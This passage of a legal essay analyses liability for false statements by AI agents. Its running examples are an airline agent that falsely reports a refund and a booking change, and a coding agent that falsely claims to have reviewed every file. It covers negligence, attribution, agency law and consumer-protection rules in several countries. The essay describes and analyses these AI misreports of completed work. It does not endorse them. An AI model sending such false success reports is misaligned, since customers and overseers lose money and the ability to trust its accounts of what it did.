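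Even the $155 may not be recoverable in full. Wong argues that English courts would apply a six-step test from two 2021 Supreme Court decisions, and that the hardest step would be the scope of the duty, which limits liability to the kinds of loss the duty was meant to prevent. A court would look at the business's representations about what its chatbot could do, and at their purpose.

The $120 should pass this test. People take "your booking has been changed" to mean they need do nothing more, and the price rose while she did nothing. The $35 is less certain, because the airline could argue that it confirms refunds to record a payment and takes no responsibility for how customers manage their bank accounts. She could reply that anyone told that $686 is on its way will plan around it.

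### What counts as carelessness

Her claim is weakest on the third element. Slaughter and May, summarizing the final UKJT statement, report that a court should look for careless acts that permitted the false output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than focus on the output itself. A false message therefore doesn't prove negligence by itself, and the customer has to identify something that people at the airline did badly or failed to do.

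According to HSF Kramer's summary, the draft treats the choice of model, and the decision to use AI at all, as part of the inquiry into physical harm. It expects professionals such as lawyers and auditors to carry out due diligence on the system, test it enough to show that it suits the task, and oversee what it produces. An airline isn't a professional adviser, but a court could reasonably ask the same things about an agent that handles customers' money.

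Models differ so much in how often they make false reports that an airline would find it hard to defend choosing one on price without measuring that rate.

A test has to be large enough to find the problem. Suppose that 0.6% of an agent's conversations end in a false success, a tenth of the overall rate in Advani's data. A test of 100 conversations would have about a 55% chance (0.994^100) of including none. The airline would need to test about 500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Its staff would also have to compare each message with the database, because a false success reads like a real one.

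A deployer's most damaging omission would be failing to check the agent's messages against the record. Courts commonly decide what care is reasonable by weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it. At Advani's 6% rate, an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month would send about 600 false messages. If one in ten of those customers lost $155, they would lose $9,300 a month in total. Over a year or two, software that holds back a refund message when the log contains no successful refund would probably cost much less than those losses. No court has yet held that a deployer must install such a check, but the argument for requiring one is strong.

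Deployers will argue that nobody can predict everything a model will write, which is a better defence for wrong policy statements than for false reports. According to HSF Kramer, the UKJT's draft predicts that courts will sometimes accept a limit to the due diligence and monitoring that can be demanded of professionals, and will sometimes conclude that they should not have used AI at all. False reports are easier to monitor. Software can catch a false refund message by checking for a payment, whereas to catch an error like the one in *Moffatt* it would have to understand a free-text answer and compare it with the airline's policies. In this respect, the refund customer's case is stronger than Moffatt's would have been against a language model.

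The same is true when an agent claims to have read everything it was given. If a consultancy uses an agent to review a client's files and passes on the agent's claim that it read them all, the consultancy could have checked that claim against the log.

Complaints also matter because they can show that a business knew of a fault. The first customer to report a missing refund may struggle to show that the airline ignored a known fault, but the fiftieth will not. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee wrote that the airline had noted the chatbot's error. If a business learns of such an error and decides to leave the system unchanged, later customers can call that new decision careless.

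The customer will have little of this evidence when she begins her claim. She has a copy of the message and a bank statement, while the airline has the test results and the complaints. Enyo Law advise parties to consider early whether audit logs, model cards and testing documents exist and how to preserve them. But few people will pay a lawyer or an expert to review this material for a claim of $155.

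A tribunal could fill this gap in the evidence with an adverse inference. Rivers drew one only about the bereavement fare, but the same reasoning applies to care because the airline is again best placed to produce the evidence. If it produces none, a tribunal may infer that it tested the chatbot poorly or not at all. This is probably the best explanation of how Moffatt won on the third element. The customer formally has to prove carelessness, but an airline that offers no evidence of its precautions is likely to lose.

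### What a careful deployer would owe

Suppose instead that the airline produces good evidence that it tested the agent on thousands of conversations, compared the agent's messages with its own records, and installed a check that blocks refund messages without a matching payment. Then its payment company's system confirms a refund that never went through. The agent's message passes the check, and the customer loses $155.

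She would probably lose her negligence claim. Freshfields quote the UKJT's conclusion that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on her. They also quote the UKJT's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That passage concerns causation, so it prevents a careless airline from escaping liability by blaming the agent's independent behavior, but it doesn't make a careful airline liable.

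Testing protects the airline only if it acts on the results. If its tests had shown false refund messages and it had launched the agent without a check for them, the test report would be the customer's best evidence. An airline that did no testing is no safer from liability, since failing to test is itself careless.

Leaving aside disclaimers and consumer statutes, the airline would owe the following amounts:

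| | Airline was careless | Airline took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Fare rules entitled her to the refund | $841 ($686 in contract and $155 in negligence) | $686 in contract |
| Fare rules did not entitle her to it | $155 in negligence | Nothing |

The contract could give her a stronger claim. If it entitled her to change flights at the earlier price and the airline failed to make the change when she asked, she could claim the extra $120 for breach, however careful the airline had been. The airline could also have promised that its agent's confirmations would be accurate. HSF Kramer report the UKJT's view that a developer who warrants a level of accuracy is in breach if the system falls short, even if the developer used all proper care and skill. The same reasoning would apply to an airline that made such a promise.

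## When a system's words count as the company's own

A claim for misrepresentation requires a statement by the defendant. In *Moffatt*, Rivers dealt with this briefly, reasoning that the chatbot's answer was Air Canada's because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The refund customer may need a fuller argument. She can sue on the existing terms of her contract without showing that the agent's message was the airline's own, but she has to show this if she claims negligent misrepresentation or deceit, or argues that the message changed her contract. According to Enyo Law, the UKJT found no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person.

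Lawyers call this step attribution. A court could treat the agent as the airline's instrument, borrow from the law on human agents, ask what the airline led its customers to believe, or apply statutes written for automated contracts. Attribution only establishes who made the statement, so the customer still has to prove the rest of her claim, including carelessness if she sues in negligence.

### The system as an instrument

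A letter is the sender's statement even though a printer produced it. Within three weeks in 2026, three German courts considered whether a company is likewise responsible for text that an AI writes, and they disagreed.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled first, on May 12. Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. A visitor asked whether the company's two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot wrote that they were and offered an appointment. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and in two other answers the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment.

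Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it would write, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. The court called the chatbot a technical means that the company used to communicate with patients. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. No human took part in producing each contract, but the business behind the software was still held responsible for it. The Hamm court acknowledged that the older program may have differed because it used text that people had written in advance. It did not think this mattered, because the company and its IT contractor had chosen to use the chatbot in that form.

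The court's best evidence of control was what Aesthetify did after the complaint. The company added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that suppressed the word in answers. The court did not need to find carelessness to order the company to stop and to pay €260 toward the cost of the association's warning letter. A finding of carelessness would have faced the good objection that these changes prove only that the company could prevent the error once it knew about it.

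This reasoning applies well to the refund message. The airline chose the agent's tools, wrote its instructions and could have blocked any refund message that lacked a matching payment. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Hamm decision and *Moffatt* as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. But the Hamm ruling may be overturned. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

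### Google's AI Overviews

On May 28, the Munich Regional Court applied similar reasoning to a search engine. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary shown with the search results. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes.

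The overview had mixed the publisher up with other businesses. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained on February 2, but a similar overview appeared eight days later.

Under German law, someone whose rights a publication infringes can ask a court to stop it without proving fault. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts had treated ordinary search engines as indirect "interferers", which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. Google claimed the same treatment. The court instead held Google directly responsible, because the overview answered the query in its own words, arranged the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

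The court also explained why the older protection for search engines did not apply. The Federal Court of Justice had excused search engines from checking every page because people cannot sensibly use the internet without them. AI Overviews are not necessary in that way, since the links already let people find what they need. Google could also compare each overview with the pages behind it. The court added that without a claim against Google the publisher might have no adequate remedy, since it could not sue the linked websites for statements they had never made. The refund customer could make the same argument, since it is hard to see whose statement the message would be if not the airline's.

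Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement with more research does not usually excuse the person who made it. It compared the overview to a front-page headline, which can be unlawful by itself if it makes sense without the article. The overview was a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. An agent's report is also meant to save the reader work.

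But the complaints in Munich came from the businesses that the overview described, not from readers who had relied on it, so the court did not have to decide whether relying on it was reasonable. Someone who sues because she relied on a false report does have to prove that her reliance was reasonable. The fact that she could have checked the report can therefore still count against her, as it might against a programmer who could have opened the log.

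The ruling is also only an interim injunction, granted on provisional evidence. The court awarded no damages and rejected two of the publisher's requests. It suggested that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after a complaint, but did not decide the point because the publisher had already complained. If later courts adopt that limit, the first customer to receive a false message could be worse off than those who receive it after a complaint.

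### A contrary ruling in Berlin

Vetrugno cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Munich and Hamm and concludes that German courts are converging. LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich judgment, does not fit this pattern. A member of a perfume group asked the court to stop a search engine's AI from naming its brands in lists of cheaper imitations, and the court refused. It held that the operator had only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites contained, and that it neither steered the content of the AI's text nor gave the impression that the text was part of its own commercial communication.

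Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two rulings as opposing sides of an emerging debate. They differ partly because of the law involved. A trademark owner must show that the defendant itself used the mark, which under EU case law requires active conduct, control over the use, and use in the defendant's own commercial communication. The facts also differed, because the Berlin texts summarized comparisons from other websites, whereas the Munich overview contained new claims.

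The courts do seem to disagree about control, though. The Munich judges thought Google's control of the algorithms was enough, while the Berlin judges looked for control over the text. No company decides each sentence that a language model writes, so the Berlin approach would defeat the instrument argument in most cases if courts extended it beyond trademarks. The airline would still be a poor candidate for this defense, because its agent was reporting on the airline's own dealings with a customer, in the airline's own chat window, rather than summarizing other people's websites.

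The coding example differs because the tool may be the instrument of more than one company. If it is the employer's instrument, the report is the employer's own statement, and an employer can't sue itself for misleading its staff. The Munich reasoning suggests that the report is the developer's statement when the developer sells the finished tool, since the developer offers the AI to the public and controls how it works. None of these courts considered a report about work that a user had assigned.

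### Borrowing from agency law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, explains in a series on agentic AI that this relationship arises when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. An agent has **actual authority** to do what the principal has told it to do, in words or through a course of dealing. It has **apparent authority** when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

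A computer program can't consent to anything, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute, holds that a program cannot be an agent or a principal. It describes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Strictly applied, agency law therefore leads back to the instrument argument.

A court could still use apparent authority by analogy. The airline put the agent on its customer-service page and let it change bookings, so a customer could reasonably believe it was authorized to confirm refunds. A system prompt telling the agent never to approve a refund above $500 would not help the airline, because an instruction the customer never saw can't make her belief unreasonable.

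How much the analogy helps the customer depends on what the agent wrote. "We will refund $686" is a promise, and an agent with apparent authority can bind its principal to a promise even if the principal had privately forbidden it. If the agent instead wrote "We have refunded $686", that is a report. Attributing it to the airline means the airline made a false statement, but doesn't by itself mean the airline owes her $686. She could argue that a business confirms a refund only when it accepts that it owes one. That makes the message useful evidence if the fare rules are unclear, but it won't override rules that plainly exclude a refund.

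Under the related doctrine of ratification, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act may have to treat the act as authorized. This would apply if the agent had sold the customer an upgrade without permission and the airline had kept her money after finding out. The doctrine is of little use when the agent sends a false refund message, because the message gives the airline no deal to accept.

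### Why vicarious liability does not fit

An airline can't be vicariously liable for its AI agent, because that would require the agent to have committed a wrong, and a program can't commit one when it owes no duties. Apparent authority has the same problem when a third party sues in tort rather than contract, because the Restatement makes the principal liable for a tort that the agent has committed.

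A court might avoid this problem if a software firm runs the agent for the airline, because the firm is a legal person. Frankfurt Kurnit discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. The theory was that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The case doesn't establish that software can be an agent, and it offers little guidance on false statements. But it suggests that an outside supplier's role is worth examining before a claimant gives up on agency law.

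A company might also owe a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else, however carefully it chooses them. Mishcon de Reya note that the final UKJT statement expands its discussion of these duties. English courts have recognized them mainly for people in another's care, such as hospital patients and school pupils, so an airline passenger waiting for a refund is unlikely to qualify.

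### How far courts should follow the analogy

Schneier (2026) takes the strongest position in *AI and Liability*, arguing that AI agents are the agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for the mistakes of the human writers it hires and is bound by the contracts its human agents sign. If using AI removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even when the AI did the job worse.

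Schneier accepts that this could be expensive. He cites tests in which Google's AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time and estimates that, at more than 5 trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. The estimate is too high if some searches produce no overview, and he expects most of the errors to be harmless. Even so, the choice of attribution rule matters a lot to companies operating at this scale.

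His argument about incentives is convincing, but it leaves out the problem of fault. An airline may be liable for a clerk's carelessness even if it trained and supervised him well, whereas a customer misled by an AI agent has to show that someone behind it was careless. To treat the two cases alike, a court would have to hold the airline liable whenever a human who sent the same message would have been careless. That would give customers of careful airlines much of the protection they have when a clerk misleads them. It would not help when the payment company's system had wrongly confirmed the refund, since a careful clerk would have believed the confirmation too.

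Desai and Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), also hold humans responsible for what AI agents do, but they don't think this requires treating the software as a legal agent. They argue against giving it legal personhood, however much it resembles a human agent, and put more weight on technical controls over how programs interact. Their approach fits the refund case well, because checking the payment record would prevent the false message. It is less useful to a customer who has already lost money and needs to know whom to sue.

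Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as an agent's discretion and the information that its principal lacks. The usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement were designed for people, and he doubts that they will work as well on AI agents, which act quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. This limited use of agency law seems the most sensible one for a court applying existing law. Agency law can help the court decide whether a customer reasonably took a message to come from the airline. But vicarious liability requires a careless person, and agency law can't provide one, so Schneier's proposal would need a change in the law.

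### Holding out and adoption

The UKJT looks at what the company did, which avoids the question of whether software can be an agent. According to Enyo Law, a company may be liable for a chatbot's statement if it held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, expressly or impliedly represented that the chatbot's statements were correct, or adopted the statement. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this analysis may well influence the first English case.

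The refund customer's easiest argument is holding out, meaning that the airline presented the agent as speaking for it. The airline put its name and logo on the chat window and sent customers there instead of to a clerk, and the agent probably wrote "we". She does not have to prove anything about the model. The argument is weaker if the chat window carries another company's name, or if she reached the airline through her own AI assistant. In the second case, the airline may never have said anything to her about the assistant that gave her the report.

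A representation that the chatbot is correct works differently, because the company's people make it. Suppose the airline's website promises that "our assistant can confirm your refund instantly". An employee wrote or approved that sentence, so the customer can sue over it without attributing the agent's message to anyone. She would have to show that the sentence was untrue, for example because the agent often confirmed refunds that had not happened. An implied representation is harder to prove, because the airline could say that by offering the assistant it promised only convenience, not accuracy. That argument is less plausible when the assistant is the only way to get a confirmation.

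Adoption requires a person to make the system's statement their own after the system has produced it. If the customer calls the airline and an employee who has read the agent's note tells her the refund has gone through, the employee has made the statement again. An employee who repeats the coding agent's report to a colleague, saying "Every file has been checked," does the same. An automatic email that repeats the agent's message probably isn't adoption, since nobody at the airline has considered the message, but it would strengthen the argument that the airline held the agent out as speaking for it.

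A company that reviews its agent's messages makes it easier to prove that it adopted them. Enyo Law report a similar rule for defamation, where anyone who manually reviews AI output before publication is liable as an editor. These rules give deployers a reason not to check, but for false reports this would usually be a mistake, because a customer can often rely on holding out instead of adoption, and a failure to check the messages is the best evidence that the deployer was careless.

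### Rules for automated contracts

Legislators faced part of this problem long before language models, when businesses began to take orders by computer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. The Act does not make the program an agent in the traditional sense. Under the Act, a person can form a contract by dealing with an electronic agent, and two electronic agents can form one even if no individual was aware of their actions. The official commentary explains that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, and it anticipates programs that act autonomously.

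The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which a United Nations commission adopted in 2024, is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. When an automated system acts to form or perform a contract, the Model Law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The other party may be unable to rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. For example, a customer who received confirmation of a $68,600 refund on a $686 ticket could not expect to keep the refund.

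These rules matter most for the other half of the airline agent's message, which told the customer that the agent had changed her booking after she asked for a different flight. If her contract let the airline decide whether to allow the change, the message looks like acceptance of her request. The Act would stop the airline from arguing that there was no agreement because no human had approved it. The airline would then have to honor the change at the earlier price, and she could claim the extra $120 for breach of contract without proving carelessness.

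These rules are harder to apply to "Your refund has been processed" because the message describes performance and contains no offer that a customer could accept. The statutes help establish that the message came from the airline, but they don't make it true or determine whether sending it was careless. They help even less with claims about how much work was done. An employee who reads "I reviewed every file" has received a report about finished work, and the message forms no new contract.

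### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a developer's own chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the dispute. In 2025, a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, wrote that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

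The judgment is not public, so outside accounts rely heavily on the court's announcements. These accounts differ on the judgment's date. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG places it in January 2026, but King & Wood Mallesons cite a court notice of December 29, 2025, which reported that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side appealed.

The court first decided that the promise did not bind the provider. Under Chinese law, an AI is not a person and cannot make a promise. The chatbot was also not the provider's agent, representative or messenger. A messenger delivers what someone else has decided to say, and there was no evidence that the provider had decided to offer compensation through the chatbot. The court also found that the man could not reasonably rely on the promise because the output of such systems is so uncertain.

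The court separately considered whether the provider was liable in tort for the false campus information. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the man had to prove fault. It did not expect the provider to check the accuracy of every answer, because users of a general-purpose chatbot can ask about anything. The provider did have to warn users about the system's limits and use the industry's standard technical safeguards. The court found no fault because the provider had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had produced evidence of its safeguards. The man had also suffered no actual harm, which would have been a serious obstacle to his claim even if the provider had been careless.

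### A general assistant and a service channel

The Hangzhou ruling can be reconciled with *Moffatt* because the two chatbots had different jobs. Air Canada's chatbot was there to tell customers about Air Canada, and customers have good reason to think that an airline knows its own refund policy. The Hangzhou chatbot answered questions on any subject, and its provider had no special knowledge of university campuses. Users have much less reason to think that a developer stands behind everything its chatbot writes about subjects other than its own business.

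This explains the chatbot's answer about the campus better than its promise, which concerned the provider's own money. The important fact about the promise is that the provider had not given the chatbot the job of settling claims. The airline, by contrast, gave its agent a tool for paying refunds so that it could deal with customers like her. Even under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, she could argue that the airline used the agent to communicate its decisions. The tools a company gives a system may turn out to be some of the best evidence of what it authorized the system to say.

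The type of system does not explain every result. Google's AI Overview also covers any subject, yet the Munich court attributed its statements to Google.

| Decision | System | Who sued | Remedy sought | Was the output the company's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (2024) | Airline's website chatbot | Customer who relied on it | Damages | Yes |
| Hangzhou Internet Court (2025) | General-purpose chatbot | User | Damages | No, as to the promise |
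| Hamm Higher Regional Court (2026) | Clinic's website chatbot | Consumer association | Order to stop | Yes |
| LG München I (2026) | AI search summary | Businesses it described | Order to stop | Yes |
| LG Berlin II (2026) | AI search summary and chat mode | Perfume company | Order to stop | No, under trademark law |

The Munich and Hangzhou results are easier to reconcile because the claimants sought different remedies. The publisher wanted Google to stop harming its reputation, and didn't have to prove fault or reliance. The Chinese user wanted money, which required proof of both fault and loss. The Hangzhou provider had also displayed clear warnings, whereas the Munich judges saw nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable.

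The Hangzhou reasoning would apply more directly to a programmer who sues the developer of a coding tool over a false report than to the airline's customer, because the tool is general-purpose, its maker does not know what files the programmer has, and it probably warns users to check the results. But the Hangzhou court excused the provider partly because nobody could verify answers on every subject. "I reviewed every file" is a claim about the tool's own activity, which ordinary software can compare with the log. A developer that supplies both the model and the program around it would have a much harder time arguing that such a check was impossible.

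## Consumer-protection law and statutes that bar blaming the AI

A customer whose negligence claim fails because the airline took reasonable care may still succeed under consumer-protection law, which bans businesses from misleading consumers. In the US, the UK, the EU and Australia, a business can break the ban without meaning to and without being careless. But legislators wrote these rules largely for public authorities to enforce, so a breach doesn't always get the customer her money back.

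### How a misleading-practice rule works

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a typical test for whether a business misleads consumers. The business must give them false information, or otherwise be likely to deceive them, about matters such as price, after-sale assistance or their rights. This must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not have made otherwise. Such decisions include choosing not to act, for example by not using a right under a contract. The test assumes an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious.

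*UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, shows how strict this test is. A Hungarian customer, Szabó, wanted to cancel his cable subscription on the last day he had paid for, so he asked the company, UPC, which period his annual invoice covered. UPC replied that the period ran from January 11, 2010 to February 10, 2011, a month too long. Szabó chose his cancellation date accordingly, and UPC billed him another 5,243 forints. A consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court set the fine aside. It reasoned that a typing error affecting one customer was not a "practice", that UPC had not meant to mislead him, and that he could have found the right date elsewhere.

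The Court of Justice rejected all of these arguments. One wrong statement to one consumer is enough, because the Directive sets no minimum number and a consumer would find it extremely hard to prove that the same business had misled others. UPC's lack of intent was irrelevant, and authorities can act without proof of negligence or actual loss. It also didn't matter that the sum was small or that Szabó could have checked. Once a statement meets the test for a misleading practice, nobody has to show separately that the business fell short of professional standards.

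### The refund message under this test

The airline's agent falsely claimed to have changed the booking and refunded $686, and an average customer would have believed it. The false claims also affected the customer's decision not to contact the airline again to insist on the change or the refund. The message therefore meets the test, even if the airline had checked the agent thoroughly.

*UPC* is in some ways a closer precedent for her than *Moffatt*. Like her, Szabó was already a customer when he received false information about his own account, and it affected how he used a right under his contract. UPC did not claim to have completed any work, but this difference should not matter. The Court of Justice asked whether the business had communicated objectively wrong information that could adversely influence the consumer's decision, and a false claim to have paid a refund meets that test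 as well as a wrong date does.

A pattern of false messages can still affect the penalty. The Court of Justice left sanctions to national law and allowed authorities to consider how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it caused. An airline might pay a small fine for one false refund message but should expect a much larger fine if it sends hundreds a month and ignores the complaints. Regulators with limited staff are also more likely to investigate repeated false messages than a single one.

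### Who enforces the rules and who gets paid

In the US, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The Commission does not have to prove intent, but it must consider a case to be in the public interest, so it is unlikely to bring one over a single message to one customer.

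Only the Commission can enforce section 5, so a misled customer cannot sue under it. The Commission also has limited power to recover money for her. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not obtain refunds for consumers by its usual method of going straight to federal court. Under one remaining route, the Commission must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show for a message no human wrote, unless the business knew its agent was sending false confirmations.

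In the US, Section 5 does not cover air carriers; the Department of Transportation polices their deceptive practices under a similar statute. Federal law also blocks many claims against airlines under state consumer law, as the Supreme Court held in 1995 in a dispute about frequent-flyer miles. A better example for American rules is therefore a furniture store whose agent falsely reports a $686 refund, after which the customer's bank charges her the same $35 overdraft fee.

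In the UK, the main statute is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce without going to court. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA warns that businesses could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and might have to compensate affected consumers. These powers are meant to protect consumers as a group, so a single false message is poorly suited to enforcement action even if it breaks the law.

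A UK customer's own right to redress is narrower, because it applies only if a misleading practice was a significant factor in her decision to enter a contract or make a payment. Moffatt's case would fit, but the refund customer had already bought her ticket, and she knew the truth by the time she paid the extra $120. Even when the right applies, a business can defeat a claim for damages by proving both that the false statement was a mistake or someone else's fault and that the business took all reasonable precautions.

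EU countries can leave enforcement to a public authority, as Hungary did in *UPC*, or let others sue, as Germany does. The consumer association used the German rules to sue the cosmetic clinic in Hamm. Since May 2022, EU law has required member states to give harmed consumers access to compensation, but each country may set conditions. In Germany, for example, consumers get damages only if the business acted intentionally or carelessly.

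Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is the most useful of these rules to someone who wants her money back. It bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and anyone who loses money because of it can sue for the loss. The High Court of Australia confirmed in *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013) that a company can break this rule even if it acted honestly and reasonably. According to the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission administers the law jointly with state and territory agencies.

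| Rule | Public enforcer | Is fault needed for a breach? | Can the customer recover her loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US) | Federal Trade Commission | No | She cannot sue, and the Commission can recover money only in limited cases |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (UK) | CMA and other authorities | No | Through the CMA, or by suing if the practice led to a contract or payment |
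| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | National authorities, and in some countries associations and competitors | No | Yes, on conditions set by each country |
| Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law | ACCC, state and territory agencies | No | Yes, without proving fault |

Fault therefore often matters again when the customer seeks compensation. The careful airline whose payment company wrongly confirmed a refund would probably defeat a negligence claim, and in Germany it would probably not owe damages for the misleading practice either. In Australia, the customer could still recover her $155, though a court may reduce an award if her own carelessness contributed to the loss.

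Section 18 also helps some people the Directive leaves out. The Directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover an employer who relies on a coding agent's false report. Section 18 has no such limit, so an Australian employer could use it against the company that sold the tool. It would be less useful to the colleague who approved the release, because the High Court held in 1990 that a foreman's wrong safety information to a worker was not conduct in trade or commerce, and one employee's report to another looks similar.

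### Regulators' guidance on AI agents

The CMA has addressed AI agents most directly. In its guidance of March 9, 2026, it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) reports that the CMA regards its new power to fine businesses directly as also covering conduct by AI agents.

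Comparing the AI agent to an employee works better here than it did for vicarious liability. Under the consumer rules, a business that misleads its customer breaks the law itself, so no one has to show that an employee was careless or treat the agent as an employee.

The CMA advises businesses to test agents before launch, monitor them, keep a human involved in checking their decisions, and fix problems quickly. For example, it says that if an agent handles refunds, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. This can help catch a wrong decision about who is entitled to a refund. To catch a false report that the business had paid a refund, the reviewer would also need the payment records.

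In another of the examples, a price-comparison service uses an agent to find the cheapest deals, and the CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it looked at and what data it searched. If the agent claimed to have compared every deal after searching only a few suppliers, the service would be making the same kind of false report about coverage as a coding agent that falsely claims to have read every file. A customer who then bought a more expensive deal would have a better claim to redress than the refund customer, because the false report led directly to a purchase.

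RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding, so a court could disagree with it. But a business that ignored the guidance would have trouble arguing that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

Australian authorities have mostly relied on existing law. The Treasury concluded in October 2025 that the law's broad principles were generally well suited to AI, and that the ACCC's powers did not need to change because of AI. Two months later, the ACCC's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) listed misleading conduct among the risks of AI to consumers. FS Sustainability's *AI washing and cyber washing* gives the example of a business whose chatbot invents information, which could breach the law's bans on misleading conduct and false representations.

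### Passing on someone else's claim

A business can still argue that the misleading statement was not its own. Google won with this argument in Australia in 2013, in a case about advertisements on its search page between 2005 and 2008. People who searched for certain businesses saw "sponsored links" that had the business's name in the headline but led to a competitor's website. Everyone eventually accepted that the advertisements were misleading, and the remaining dispute was whether Google, as well as the advertisers, had misled people by displaying them.

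The trial judge decided that it had not, because ordinary users would have understood that the links were advertisements and that Google was only passing them on. An appeal court disagreed. It treated each link as Google's own answer to a search and emphasized that Google's technology had created what appeared on the screen.

The High Court of Australia restored the trial judge's result. Three judges explained that a company that passes on another's misleading claim is responsible if ordinary audience members would think it had adopted or endorsed the claim. Google had not done so. The advertiser chose the headline, the text, the web address and the keywords that made the link appear, so Google did not create the links "in any authorial sense". The page also labeled them as sponsored and showed the advertiser's address.

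Almost none of the facts that helped Google would help an airline that made the same argument about its agent, claiming that another company's model wrote the refund message and the airline only displayed it. No outside advertiser chose the words. The developer trained the model, but it did not decide to tell this customer that she had a refund. She saw the airline's name in the chat window and had no reason to think the message came from anyone else. Google also could not easily tell whether an advertiser was connected to the business named in the ad's headline, whereas the airline knows whether it has paid a refund.

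The appeal court's reasoning, which the High Court found wrong for advertisements, fits a language model much better. Unlike a search engine displaying an advertiser's sentence, a model creates the sentences it writes, even when it draws on other people's material. The 2013 decision would therefore give Google little help with an AI Overview like the one in the Munich case.

The defense should still apply when an agent accurately repeats a named person's claim. If a travel agency's assistant writes "The hotel reports that its pool is open", a customer can see that the hotel is the source. If it writes "The pool is open", she may reasonably think that the agency is vouching for the statement. Similarly, the airline with the faulty payment company would have some argument that it only passed on information if its agent wrote "Our payment provider has confirmed your refund", but almost none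 if the agent wrote "We have refunded you".

Justice Hayne agreed that Google should win but warned against turning adoption and endorsement into a general rule. He thought the High Court's decision depended on the ACCC's argument that Google itself had made the claims. The statute bans misleading conduct, so he thought a court should begin by asking what the company did. An airline, for example, might have put an AI agent in charge of refunds and let it confirm payments without checking them. A customer who based her case on that conduct would not have to prove that the airline had adopted each of the agent's statements.

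### California's AB 316

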